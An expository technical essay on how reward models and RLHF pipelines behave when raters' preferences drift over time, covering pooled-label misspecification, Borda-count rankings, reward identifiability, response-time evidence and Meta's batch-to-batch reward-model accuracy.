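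Some tasks produce much steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then re-rated some pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. These ratings measured similarity rather than preference, and a one-point change could still reverse a weak preference, but the result suggests that inconsistency depends partly on the question.

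### Beyond two weeks

Retests over days can measure noise, but they are unlikely to capture slow changes in values. Keswani and colleagues expect that larger changes might appear over longer periods. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same moral dilemmas three times, at somewhat longer intervals of 6–8 days. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8–20% of participants in that study switched sides on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. This is close to the kidney range despite the longer intervals, as one would expect if noise were the main cause, but the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

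Ghafouri and colleagues summarise a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people answered the same political questions months apart. On several issues, their answers were essentially random from one interview to the next, which suggests that many had no stable opinion. People whose values had changed would instead have moved from one settled answer to another.

Values seem to change over decades. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which adolescents give more weight to novelty and social approval, while older adults increasingly prioritise emotionally meaningful relationships. They also cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values and that societies change as new generations replace older ones. In a company's preference data, this generational change would shift the average label as younger raters replaced older ones,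 even if no individual rater changed their mind.

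## What does a fixed reward estimate converge to when preferences change?

Training a reward model without dates produces the same estimate whether younger raters replace older ones or the same raters change their minds, because the likelihood depends only on the labels. Collecting more labels in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise but does not move it towards anyone's current preferences.

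### The closest fixed model

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the data. Maximum likelihood, which underlies both the Bradley-Terry and the maximum-entropy objectives, usually still converges to one answer as the data grow. This is the pseudo-true value. Lecture notes from Stanford show what it is. If g is the true distribution of the data and f_θ is the fitted model, the KL divergence between them is

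D(g ‖ f_θ) = E_g[log g(X)] − E_g[log f_θ(X)]

Only the second term contains θ, so the θ that makes the data most probable on average also brings f_θ as close as possible to g. In a review of Halbert White's monograph on the subject, Shalizi describes this as convergence to "the best approximation to the truth" rather than to the truth itself.

The lecture notes assume that every observation comes from the same distribution g, but this is false when labels come from a changing population. White's theory also covers data whose distribution varies. For pooled labels, g becomes a mixture of the distributions at each date, weighted by each date's share of the labels.

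Suppose that fashion in the running example turns the other way. Raters pick the long answer 90% of the time in the first half of the data and 20% of the time in the second half. The long answer then wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of all comparisons, and the average log-likelihood of a margin m is

0.55 log σ(m) + 0.45 log(1 − σ(m))

The slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to the margin m is 0.55 − σ(m), which is zero when σ(m) = 0.55. The fitted margin is therefore log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, although raters did not split 55 to 45 in either half. With 10,000 labels for this pair, chance would typically move the fitted share by less than half a percentage point.

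A routine accuracy check would not reveal the problem. If the company sets aside a random tenth of the labels before training, the reward model's prediction of 55% will roughly match the rate in those labels. The prediction will still be 35 percentage points too low for the first half and 35 too high for the second.

Real datasets rarely contain the same pair many times, so the estimate mixes preferences from the two periods across comparisons that the reward model cannot distinguish, such as how-to questions with one long answer and one short one. If the text contains clues to its date, such as references to recent events, a flexible reward model may partly separate the two periods even without date labels.

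The fitted margin also differs from the average of the true margins, 2.20 and −1.39, which is 0.41, twice the fitted value. The logistic curve flattens as preferences become stronger, so a strong early preference adds less to the share of labels than to the average margin. The fitted and average margins can even favour different answers. If 40% of the labels come from a period when raters chose the long answer 97% of the time, and 60% from a period when they chose it 15% of the time, the average margin is 0.35 in favour of the long answer, but the long answer wins only 47.8% of the pooled comparisons.

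No method can estimate the average margin from undated labels, because raters who chose the long answer 55% of the time all year would produce the same pool as raters whose rate fell from 90% to 20%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this for different types of user, showing that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward unless the data record who gave each label. The same argument applies when preferences differ by date instead of by user type.

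### The weights are label counts

The first half of the data need not cover half the year. A company might label heavily at launch, so that three quarters of its comparisons come from the first three months. The pooled share is then

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725

which gives a margin of 0.97. Current raters prefer the short answer four to one, and may have done so for nine months, but the reward model still scores the long answer higher. It will do so whenever more than three sevenths of the labels are early.

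The formula doesn't include how long each preference lasted, how many users share it or how important it is to get it right. A developer can change the proportions by giving recent labels more weight, as Son and colleagues do, or by choosing a different window of data. Otherwise, the period in which the developer paid for the most labels counts most.

### Training magnifies the error

After training, the chatbot almost always writes the answer with the higher reward, even when the reward margin m is moderate. With a KL penalty of τ, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing the long answer instead of the short one by exp(m/τ). For this pair, exp(m) equals the odds in the pooled labels. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and τ is 0.1, the policy's odds are the label odds raised to the tenth power.

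| Labels used for training | Share choosing the long answer | Margin | Policy's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | 90% | 2.20 | About 3.5 billion to 1 for the long answer |
| Three quarters early | 72.5% | 0.97 | About 16,000 to 1 for the long answer |
| Half early, half late | 55% | 0.20 | About 7 to 1 for the long answer |
| Late only | 20% | −1.39 | About 1 million to 1 for the short answer |

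If three quarters of the labels were early, the chatbot would almost never write the answer that four in five current raters prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors that look minor when a developer fits the reward can grow in this way during policy training. The table shows the theoretical optimum, and actual training may stop well before reaching it. A stronger penalty would also reduce the error. With τ = 1, the odds in the second row would be only 2.6 to 1, because the policy would reproduce the mixture in the labels instead of exaggerating it.

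### Three or more answers

One margin can match the pooled share exactly when there are two answers, but with three or more, a single set of scores often cannot match every pair, and it is harder to predict which answer will score highest.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, solve an idealised version of this problem. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the date of a comparison. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one.

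The proof is short in the form that Halpern and colleagues give. At the best fit, every response y satisfies

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y preferred to z)

where both averages run over the responses z that raters might see against y. The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and the function is the same for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The fitted model therefore gets each response's average win rate right, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

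Siththaranjan and colleagues' version needs several conditions:

- There is a finite set of responses and an unlimited number of comparisons.
- The company draws pairs uniformly at random.
- The reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others.
- The hidden context has the same distribution for every pair. When the context is time, this means that raters compared every pair in the same proportions across the dates.

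One of their counterexamples shows what can happen even when all the conditions hold. It has three options whose values depend on an unspecified hidden variable. If that variable is a label's position in the dataset, and the options are a long, a medium and a short answer, the counterexample describes the following history, in which raters always choose the answer with the higher value.

| Part of the labels | Value of long | Value of medium | Value of short | Order of preference |
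|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | Long, medium, short |
| Next 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | Medium, short, long |
| Last 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | Short, medium, long |

In the pooled labels, the long answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the medium answer beats the short one 90% of the time. Counting each answer as tied with itself, the Borda counts are 0.57 for long, 0.60 for medium and 0.33 for short. The reward model therefore ranks them medium, long, short. Raters never held that order, and current raters put the short answer first.

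The fitted scores also don't match the pooled comparisons. They imply that the long answer beats the medium one 46% of the time and the short one 74% of the time. In the labels it beats each of them 60% of the time, so the scores get only the average of the two rates right.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Across dates, it favours answers that never ranked very low, and the medium answer was never last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes the familiar objection that Borda can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. The long answer is such an option here, and it also has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 and 2). But current raters like it least, so a company would not necessarily want a rule that chose it.

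Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace divided labels with the majority verdict before fitting the reward model. This produces a different voting rule, known as Copeland, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. If the company took each majority over the whole dataset, the long answer would win both its contests and replace the previous top answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning still recovers the order of average values if hidden context makes each response's value vary independently and with the same distribution, and a mild further condition holds. Changes over time are unlikely to affect responses independently. For example, a new taste for brevity would lower the value of all long answers together.

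### Which answers raters saw, and when

When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the choice of pairs affects how precisely a company can estimate the rewards, but not what the estimates converge to, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. When preferences have changed, the choice of pairs can also affect what the estimates converge to. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if the best Bradley-Terry fit gets any pair wrong, sampling the same responses in different proportions would produce different rewards.

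Sampling proportions can change the ranking in the three-answer example. Halpern and colleagues' theorem allows any proportions, as long as the company draws both responses from the same distribution, but the Borda count gives more weight to opponents that appear more often. If short answers make up only a tenth of the sampled responses, with the rest divided equally between long and medium, the medium answer has fewer chances to beat the short one. Its Borda count falls to about 0.50, while the long answer's is about 0.56, so the long answer moves into first place even though no rater has changed a judgement. A chatbot that had already learnt to avoid short answers could cause this shift by supplying the next batch of responses.

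The date at which raters compare each pair can matter even more. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each period, with these rewards:

| Period | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Raters never compare the long and short answers directly. If they compare long with medium early and medium with short late, the fitted margins are 0.2 and −1.2. These add up to a margin of −1.0 between long and short, so the reward model predicts the long answer wins 27% of the time. If the company reverses the schedule, the margins are −0.2 and 2.0, and the prediction rises to 86%. The preferences are the same in both cases, and both reward models fit their training labels perfectly. The Borda theorem does not apply, because raters compare each pair in only one period.

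Companies that collect labels in rounds are likely to have some of this problem, because the pairs and the dates change together.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a similar weakness. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO minimises a sum of KL divergences, one per pair, each weighted by the number of times that pair was compared. They give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with too few parameters to represent them. When most comparisons are between the first and third responses, training makes the first more probable than the second, which is the best, and the average reward falls below that of the starting model. The misfit in this example comes from the limited policy, since preferences never change. When preferences do change, a fixed reward fails to fit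 for a different reason, but the comparison counts determine the compromise in the same way.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons produce a score that depends on the sampling scheme, the assumed label model and the loss function, rather than a neutral human preference. Munos and colleagues propose learning the probability of each preference directly, with a model that takes both responses as input. In ideal conditions this removes the dependence on how often each response appears, and the model can represent pooled preferences that no set of scores could match. However, its estimate still depends on when the comparisons were collected. Trained on both halves of the running example, it would also converge to 55%.

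### Mixed criteria in a real dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons published by Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A company would get a similar mixture if it rewrote its instructions to raters halfway through the year and pooled the labels.

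Three reward models were trained on a preference dataset: one on the half labelled for helpfulness, one on the half labelled for harmlessness, and one on both. Each model then scored safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher on 52.4% of prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. If harmlessness had been the newer instruction, the combined model would have favoured harmful responses almost seven times as often as a model trained only on the current labels.

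Discarding the older half, though, would have made the model worse at predicting which response raters found more helpful. On ordinary requests, the harmlessness model was right only 49.5% of the time, about chance, while the combined model was right 68.2% of the time. The two halves also contain different conversations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of changing the instruction.

### Demonstrations from different dates

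Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when a developer pools demonstrations from different times. If a driver takes the interstate from a junction in the spring and the back road in the autumn, a single reward function can make both choices optimal only if it assigns them equal value. Ng and Russell's method assumes optimal behaviour, so it would infer that the driver was indifferent, even though the driver had a clear preference in each season.

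The maximum-entropy method finds a compromise instead. For a single repeated choice between two routes, the arithmetic is the same as for raters. When trips differ, the compromise no longer depends only on the number of trips, because trips with larger differences between routes have more influence on the average counts that the method matches.

Suppose each trip offers two routes that differ only in their interstate mileage, and the value a driver places on ten interstate miles falls from 0.73 to −1.39. The record contains 100 trips from each period. If the difference is always ten miles, the driver takes the route with more interstate miles on 67% of early trips and 20% of late ones, and a single value fitted to all 200 trips is −0.25. If the difference is 30 miles on early trips and ten on late ones, the driver takes that route on 90% of early trips, and the fitted value is +0.40. The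 change in preferences and the number of trips are the same in both cases, but the estimate changes sign because the early routes differ by more interstate miles in the second. A route planner that maximised the second estimate would always choose the interstate, even though the driver now avoids it on four trips out of five.

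## Can choices alone show what has changed?

A route planner that recorded the date of each trip could fit spring and autumn separately instead of compromising between them. The dates would show when the driver's choices changed, but often not why, because different changes in a person can lead to the same choices. Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help, because reward functions are usually not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind would not single out one reward function. This is true even when preferences never change.

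### What stays unknown when preferences are fixed

Raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt, and only the difference between the two rewards affects their predicted choices. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward model might score two answers to a medical question at 3 and 1, and two jokes at 103 and 101, but this would not mean that people value jokes more than medical advice.

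*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown about reward even with unlimited data from several sources. For comparisons, it assumes Bradley-Terry noise of a known strength. If raters could compare any two stretches of behaviour, including one of length zero, their choices would determine the reward of everything that can happen. Comparing behaviour with a zero-length stretch sets a zero point for reward, which comparing two answers to a prompt never does.

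Noise makes comparisons more informative. A rater who always picks the long answer reveals only that she prefers it, while one who picks it 90% of the time reveals a margin of 2.20. The margin can be inferred only if the noise has the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues warn that their results on comparisons depend heavily on this assumption.

Behaviour over several steps leaves more open. Skalse and colleagues build on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell about potential shaping, a way of altering rewards that never affects which policies are optimal. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

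R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 on one bridge and zero everywhere else. The driver gains 4.5 for driving onto the bridge and loses 5 for leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 4.5, so the two cancel and the driver behaves as before. An observer couldn't tell whether the driver enjoys reaching the bridge and dislikes leaving it, or doesn't care about either.

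Rewards can also move between the possible outcomes of one action. If a turn leads equally often to a clear road and a traffic jam, adding 1 to the reward for the clear road and subtracting 1 from the reward for the jam leaves the turn's average reward unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under two common models of noisy behaviour with a known noise level, only these two kinds of change to the rewards leave behaviour the same.

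Neither matters for finding the best policy on the same roads. But if the chance of a clear road rises to 90%, the altered reward overvalues the turn by 0.8. Observing the driver on several road networks would narrow the possibilities, as long as the driver's reward is the same on all of them. If preferences might have changed between networks, the observer can't safely combine the evidence.

### Is anyone better off?

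Once preferences can change, comparisons leave a free constant for each prompt at each date. Suppose raters choose the long answer 90% of the time in January and 60% in December, so that the margin falls from 2.20 to 0.41. All of these histories fit:

| What happened | Reward of the long answer | Reward of the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters came to like the long answer less | 2.20, then 0.41 | 0, then 0 |
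| Raters came to like the short answer more | 2.20, then 2.20 | 0, then 1.79 |
| Raters came to value both answers more | 2.20, then 5.41 | 0, then 5.00 |

A user who receives the long answer all year ends up worse off in the first row, equally well off in the second and better off in the third. Comparisons between the two answers cannot show which of these happened, however many are collected.

Thumbs-up ratings can supply the missing level only if people use the scale the same way throughout. When visitors to Chatbot Arena called more answers bad, they may have been getting less out of them or using the word "bad" more freely. A company could also let raters choose "no answer", which would give each date a zero point, but the value of having no answer can change too. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may value any reply far above none without being better off than in January.

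Carroll and colleagues suggest that, even with every reward known, the formal structure of the problem alone may sometimes be insufficient to determine which preferences a system should serve.

### Three explanations for one fall

It isn't even certain that the margin fell. At least three explanations match the two percentages exactly:

- The margin fell from 2.20 to 0.41, and raters choose as reliably as before.
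- The margin is still 2.20, but choices contain 5.4 times as much noise. In the formula for imperfect choice, β has fallen from 1 to about 0.18.
- In January, every rater chose the long answer 90% of the time. In December, 62.5% of raters still do, and the other 37.5% choose it only 10% of the time.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to December's labels would give a margin of 0.41 in every case. The long answer also wins in every case, so a company that only wants to know which answer wins can ignore the difference between the cases. The difference matters if the company has to weigh length against something else. Suppose the extra computing for a long answer costs the company as much as one unit of margin is worth. Long answers are no longer worthwhile if the margin shrank, but they still are if raters became less reliable. If the raters split into two groups, long answers are worthwhile for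 only 62.5% of them.

Other pairs provide some evidence, because a general increase in noise should affect them too. If raters preferred one answer in another pair 75% of the time in January, 5.4 times as much noise would reduce that share to 55%. If it stays at 75%, a general increase in noise can't be the explanation. If every pair moves towards 50% in this way, noise becomes more plausible, but raters who cared less about all the differences would produce the same data.

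### Preferences or mistakes?

Random noise is only one reason choices can misrepresent preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) allow for every possible kind of mistake. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

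"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. A rater who always picks the long answer might like it best and choose well, like it least and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and pick it out of habit.

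Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes p and R. Any explanation contains enough information to compute the behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into an empty explanation, such as "this person wants nothing and just acts this way". The empty explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one. Reversing the sign of R and having the planner reverse it back also takes only a few lines, so a reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

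They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would find sensible is more complex than the empty ones. It has to specify the size of each bias, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

These results assume that the observer knows the environment and the behaviour perfectly, that the behaviour is not random, and that the programming language can express operations such as negation briefly. Watching the person in more environments doesn't remove the problem.

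If the planner can change from one date to the next, any history of rewards is consistent with any history of choices. Choices alone therefore can neither refute nor establish the claim that preferences are stationary. A company that fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each month's data assumes that the planner stays fixed, so it attributes every change in choices to a change in reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone cannot supply. Few people would object to assuming that raters usually pick the answer they prefer, and this rules out the rater who picks the long answer because she likes it least. But this assumption doesn't help an observer distinguish a smaller margin from noisier choices, and a company is more likely to face that ambiguity.

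### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

In practice, a developer's model of human choice may be only roughly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong such a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They assume one fixed reward and unlimited data, but let the person's behavior differ from the learner's model of it.

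Their strictest standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can meet this standard even if it has the wrong noise level, but not if its model contains any other error. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour, as Ng and Russell did, cannot meet it if that assumption is wrong in any way. If the learner only needs to identify the best policies, assuming Boltzmann rationality works for anyone who takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often.

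An increase in noise that affects all choices equally is therefore one of the less harmful changes to miss. The learner would infer margins 5.4 times too small but still rank everything correctly. In RLHF, however, the KL penalty wouldn't shrink with the margins, so the chatbot would stay closer to the starting model, as if τ were 5.4 times larger.

Mistakes about how much people care about the future can do more damage. In the bridge example, suppose the learner assumes γ is 0.95 when it is really 0.9. A driver with reward R and a driver with the altered reward R′ behave identically, so the learner infers the same reward for both. But the two rewards are not equivalent when γ is 0.95, because each bridge crossing is then worth 0.25 less under R′. If Φ on the bridge were 5,000 instead of 5, the difference would be 250, and the inferred reward could not be close to both R and R′.

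Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in γ can matter. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. They prove that any error in γ, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same is true of errors about where actions lead. A driver who only became more patient between spring and autumn could therefore seem to have new preferences.

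These are worst cases, and a typical learner may do much better. Skalse and Abate also show that opposite rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour, but this result depends on people being almost indifferent. Two raters with reward margins of 0.01 and −0.01 for the long answer would pick it 50.25% and 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate accept that such weak rewards may be unlikely.

### Repeated answers, response times and reasons

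Other data can separate the three explanations for the fall from 90% to 60%. Suppose the company records who gave each label and asks every rater about the same pair twice in December, close enough together that preferences are unlikely to change in between. If every rater chooses the long answer 60% of the time, the probability that a rater gives the same answer twice is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the raters have split into two groups, one choosing the long answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Both figures would be higher if raters remembered their first answers.

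With rater identities, researchers can also tell whether such a split came from turnover or from people changing their minds. If turnover were the only cause, the raters who stayed would still choose the long answer 90% of the time.

Repeated answers can't distinguish a smaller margin from more noise, but response times might. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for each option builds up unevenly until it reaches one of two boundaries and the person chooses. A larger margin m makes the evidence build up faster. Let z be +1 when the rater picks the long answer and −1 when she picks the short one, and let t be the time she takes, in the model's own units. Then

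average z = tanh(m/2)

average t = tanh(m/2) / (2m)

and dividing one by the other gives

m = ½ × (average z) / (average t)

The paper keeps the noise in the evidence constant, but the last formula still holds if that noise increases. The three explanations then predict different results in December:

| Explanation | Same answer twice | Average response time compared with January | Margin from the formula |
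|---|---|---|---|
| The margin shrank | 52% | 35% longer | 0.41 |
| Noise increased | 52% | 75% shorter | 2.20 |
| Raters split into two groups | 82% | Unchanged | 0.55 |

The 0.55 in the last row is the average of the two groups' margins, 2.20 and −2.20, and describes neither group. The paper avoids this problem by assuming many raters who share the same reward.

The method also works only if the boundaries stay fixed. Tired raters might settle for less evidence before choosing. If this alone lowered the share to 60%, response times would fall by about 95% and the formula would give a margin of 11.9, so these raters would appear to have very strong preferences. When raters judge chatbot answers, much of the response time is also spent reading, so it depends on the length of the answers.

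The paper makes a stronger claim, that adapting to a new person's preferences from binary labels alone is "fundamentally impossible" even with unlimited data. Its proof doesn't support this. The proof concerns a simplified transformer that averages a rater's labels and applies a fixed linear rule to the result. In the example it uses, the average is tanh(θ/2), where θ is the rater's reward parameter. No single multiplier turns tanh(θ/2) back into θ for every rater, so this transformer fails. But a different calculation works for all of them:

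θ = log[(1 + average) / (1 − average)]

For example, an average of 0.8 gives θ = 2.20. Binary labels therefore identify the parameter here if the Bradley-Terry model holds with a known noise level. This agrees with Skalse and colleagues' finding that noisy choices reveal the strength of a preference. The theorem shows a limit of one kind of model rather than a limit of binary labels.

Response times improved predictions in the paper's experiments. With simulated raters of an unfamiliar type, GPT-2, a small language model, predicted 69.4% of choices correctly without response times and 87.5% with them. Generating the simulated times from the drift-diffusion model favoured the method. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% after 16 example choices from people unlike those in training. This suggests that response times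 contain useful information about preferences, but the experiment tested adaptation to new people, not to the same people at a later date.

Raters can also explain their choices. "I was in a hurry" and "I now need the extra steps" call for different responses from the company, even when the labels are the same. These explanations are imperfect evidence, since participants in the kidney study named more features as relevant than they seemed to use when choosing. A rater can also say whether she is glad that her preferences changed, but she will answer from her current point of view.

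### Did the chatbot cause the change?

Even if the company could establish that the margin really fell to 0.41, it would not know how much of the fall the chatbot caused. If all the raters used the chatbot, the data contain no comparison group.

Comparing heavy users with light users is not enough, because people who use a chatbot a lot may differ in ways that would have changed their preferences even without it. For instance, their jobs may increasingly call for quick answers. The company could avoid this problem by choosing half of its raters at random in January, giving them the chatbot and withholding it from the rest.

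Suppose the share of raters choosing the long answer falls from 90% to 80% without the chatbot and from 90% to 60% with it. The margin falls by 0.81 without the chatbot and by 1.79 with it, so the chatbot accounts for the remaining 0.98. This split assumes that raters in both groups choose equally reliably. If the chatbot also made people more careless, the experiment would still show that it changed their labels, but some of the apparent fall in the margin would be due to carelessness. To check whether reliability differed, the company would need repeated answers or response times from both groups.

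People denied one chatbot can still use others or read text that chatbots wrote, so the experiment would measure this chatbot's effect on people who already have some exposure to similar systems. It would also give only an average effect, so it could not show whether a particular rater's new preference was induced.

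## Do labels drift between successive rounds of RLHF?

Many companies collect new labels each time they improve a chatbot, and their records show how well one month's labels predict the next month's. In the most detailed published case, a reward model that Meta trained on labels up to September did little better than chance on October's labels. Raters may have changed their judgements, but new kinds of conversation, new raters or a weakness in the test could each explain the result.

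A developer who repeats RLHF goes through the same steps in every round:

1. Raters compare answers from the current chatbot, often in conversations that users have had with it.
2. The developer retrains the reward model, usually on the new comparisons and the old ones together.
3. The developer trains a new chatbot against that reward model.
4. The new chatbot replaces the old one, and its answers supply the next comparisons.

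The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating their safety policies. A new policy can change what developers tell raters to reward.

### Why developers collect new labels

Developers first repeated label collection because of input shift. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously for this reason, but found it hard to keep label quality high. By the time they identified a careless rater, they might already have trained the reward model on that person's labels. They recommended collecting labels in separate batches instead, which later developers did.

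In an early version of their experiment, Ziegler and colleagues had raters score texts from 1 to 10, and the scores tended to drift during training as raters adjusted to what the changing model wrote. The paper gives no figures, but the observation fits the finding from Chatbot Arena that absolute verdicts change more than comparisons do.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week for about five weeks. The reward models had become unreliable for very good answers because the data contained few of them, and each improved chatbot supplied more such answers.

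The final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons between answers from the earliest chatbot, 70% of those between answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% of those between answers from the weekly chatbots. Bai and colleagues conclude that good answers are harder to tell apart.

Evidence from Meta's Llama 2 chatbot supports this explanation. Over 14 weekly batches of labels, raters called more pairs nearly equal as the chatbot improved. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the reward model for helpfulness was right on 80.7% of pairs where raters found one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they saw almost no difference. If a quarter of all pairs moved from the first category to the second, accuracy would fall by 6.5 percentage points, about as much as it fell at Anthropic, even if raters judged the same way throughout.

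Bai and colleagues also tested whether newer data improved the chatbot. They trained one version on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages, and raters clearly preferred the second. Better coverage of good answers could explain this, but the newer labels may also have matched the raters' tastes more closely, since the raters judged both versions late in the project.

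### Meta's character chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of rounds. Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, it developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. Meta wanted people to chat more, so raters chose the more engaging of two replies.

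For static labels, raters read an existing conversation and judged the last reply. For interactive labels, they chatted with a character and judged its replies after each turn. Meta trained a Bradley-Terry reward model with 70 billion parameters on the comparisons and retrained it as each batch arrived. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly in the last four batches of 2024.

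| Type of label, and last batch used in training | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Static, October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Static, November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| Static, December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| Interactive, September | 60.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Interactive, October | 63.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
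| Interactive, November | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| Interactive, December | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

No reward model exceeded 62% accuracy for static labels or 55% for interactive ones on batches that came after its training. When Meta added a batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose by 12 to 17 points, while accuracy on older batches barely changed. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preference patterns that don't conflict with those in other batches.

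### New conversations or changed minds?

None of Meta's reward models scored below 50% on a later batch, whereas a complete reversal of preferences would have produced much lower scores. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness labels scored far below 50% on conflicting harmlessness labels, and vice versa.

A partial reversal is harder to exclude. If raters changed their minds about some of the pairs in October's static batch, the September model, normally right 72.5% of the time, would be right on only 27.5% of those pairs. Reversals on 34% of the pairs would lower its overall accuracy to 57.2%, the figure Meta observed. But a reward model could also score 57.2% without any reversals if it had never seen such conversations.

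The October model helps distinguish these explanations because Meta trained it on both months. If a third of the labels had reversed and nothing in a pair indicated its month, the model could match only one month's labels on the reversed pairs. Its accuracy would then average about 65% across the two batches, assuming they were equally large. It scored 71.5% and 72.1%, so new kinds of conversation seem more likely than widespread reversals.

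But a large reward model might recognise which month a conversation comes from and score it by that month's standard. When Bai and colleagues trained large reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, the models performed well on both. They suggest that such a model may in effect classify the data first and then score each kind by its own standard. The month of a conversation is harder to recognise than a harmful request, but Meta released a new version of the chatbot between batches, and each version may have had a style that the reward model could recognise.

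Both arguments depend on whether Nie and colleagues kept the test comparisons out of the training data, which they do not say. If the training data included those comparisons, the reward model may have memorised some of the labels. It would then score well on every batch it was trained on, even if the labels conflicted, and poorly on every later batch, even if nothing had changed.

Another experiment in the same report makes this a serious possibility. Three raters judged each pair in a set taken from user conversations, and Nie and colleagues split the pairs into training and test sets. A baseline reward model predicted a randomly chosen rater's label 59.0% of the time before training on these pairs, and the best version of the same type of model reached 60.2% after training. On pairs where all three raters agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%.

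These gains of one to four points are much smaller than the 12 to 17 points in the batch table. If about 59% is normal for pairs that a reward model has not seen, the September model's 57.2% on October's batch is only slightly below normal. The comparison isn't decisive, because the experiment may have used fewer pairs, and the batches in the table may have contained clearer choices. Still, memorisation could account for much of the apparent difference between months.

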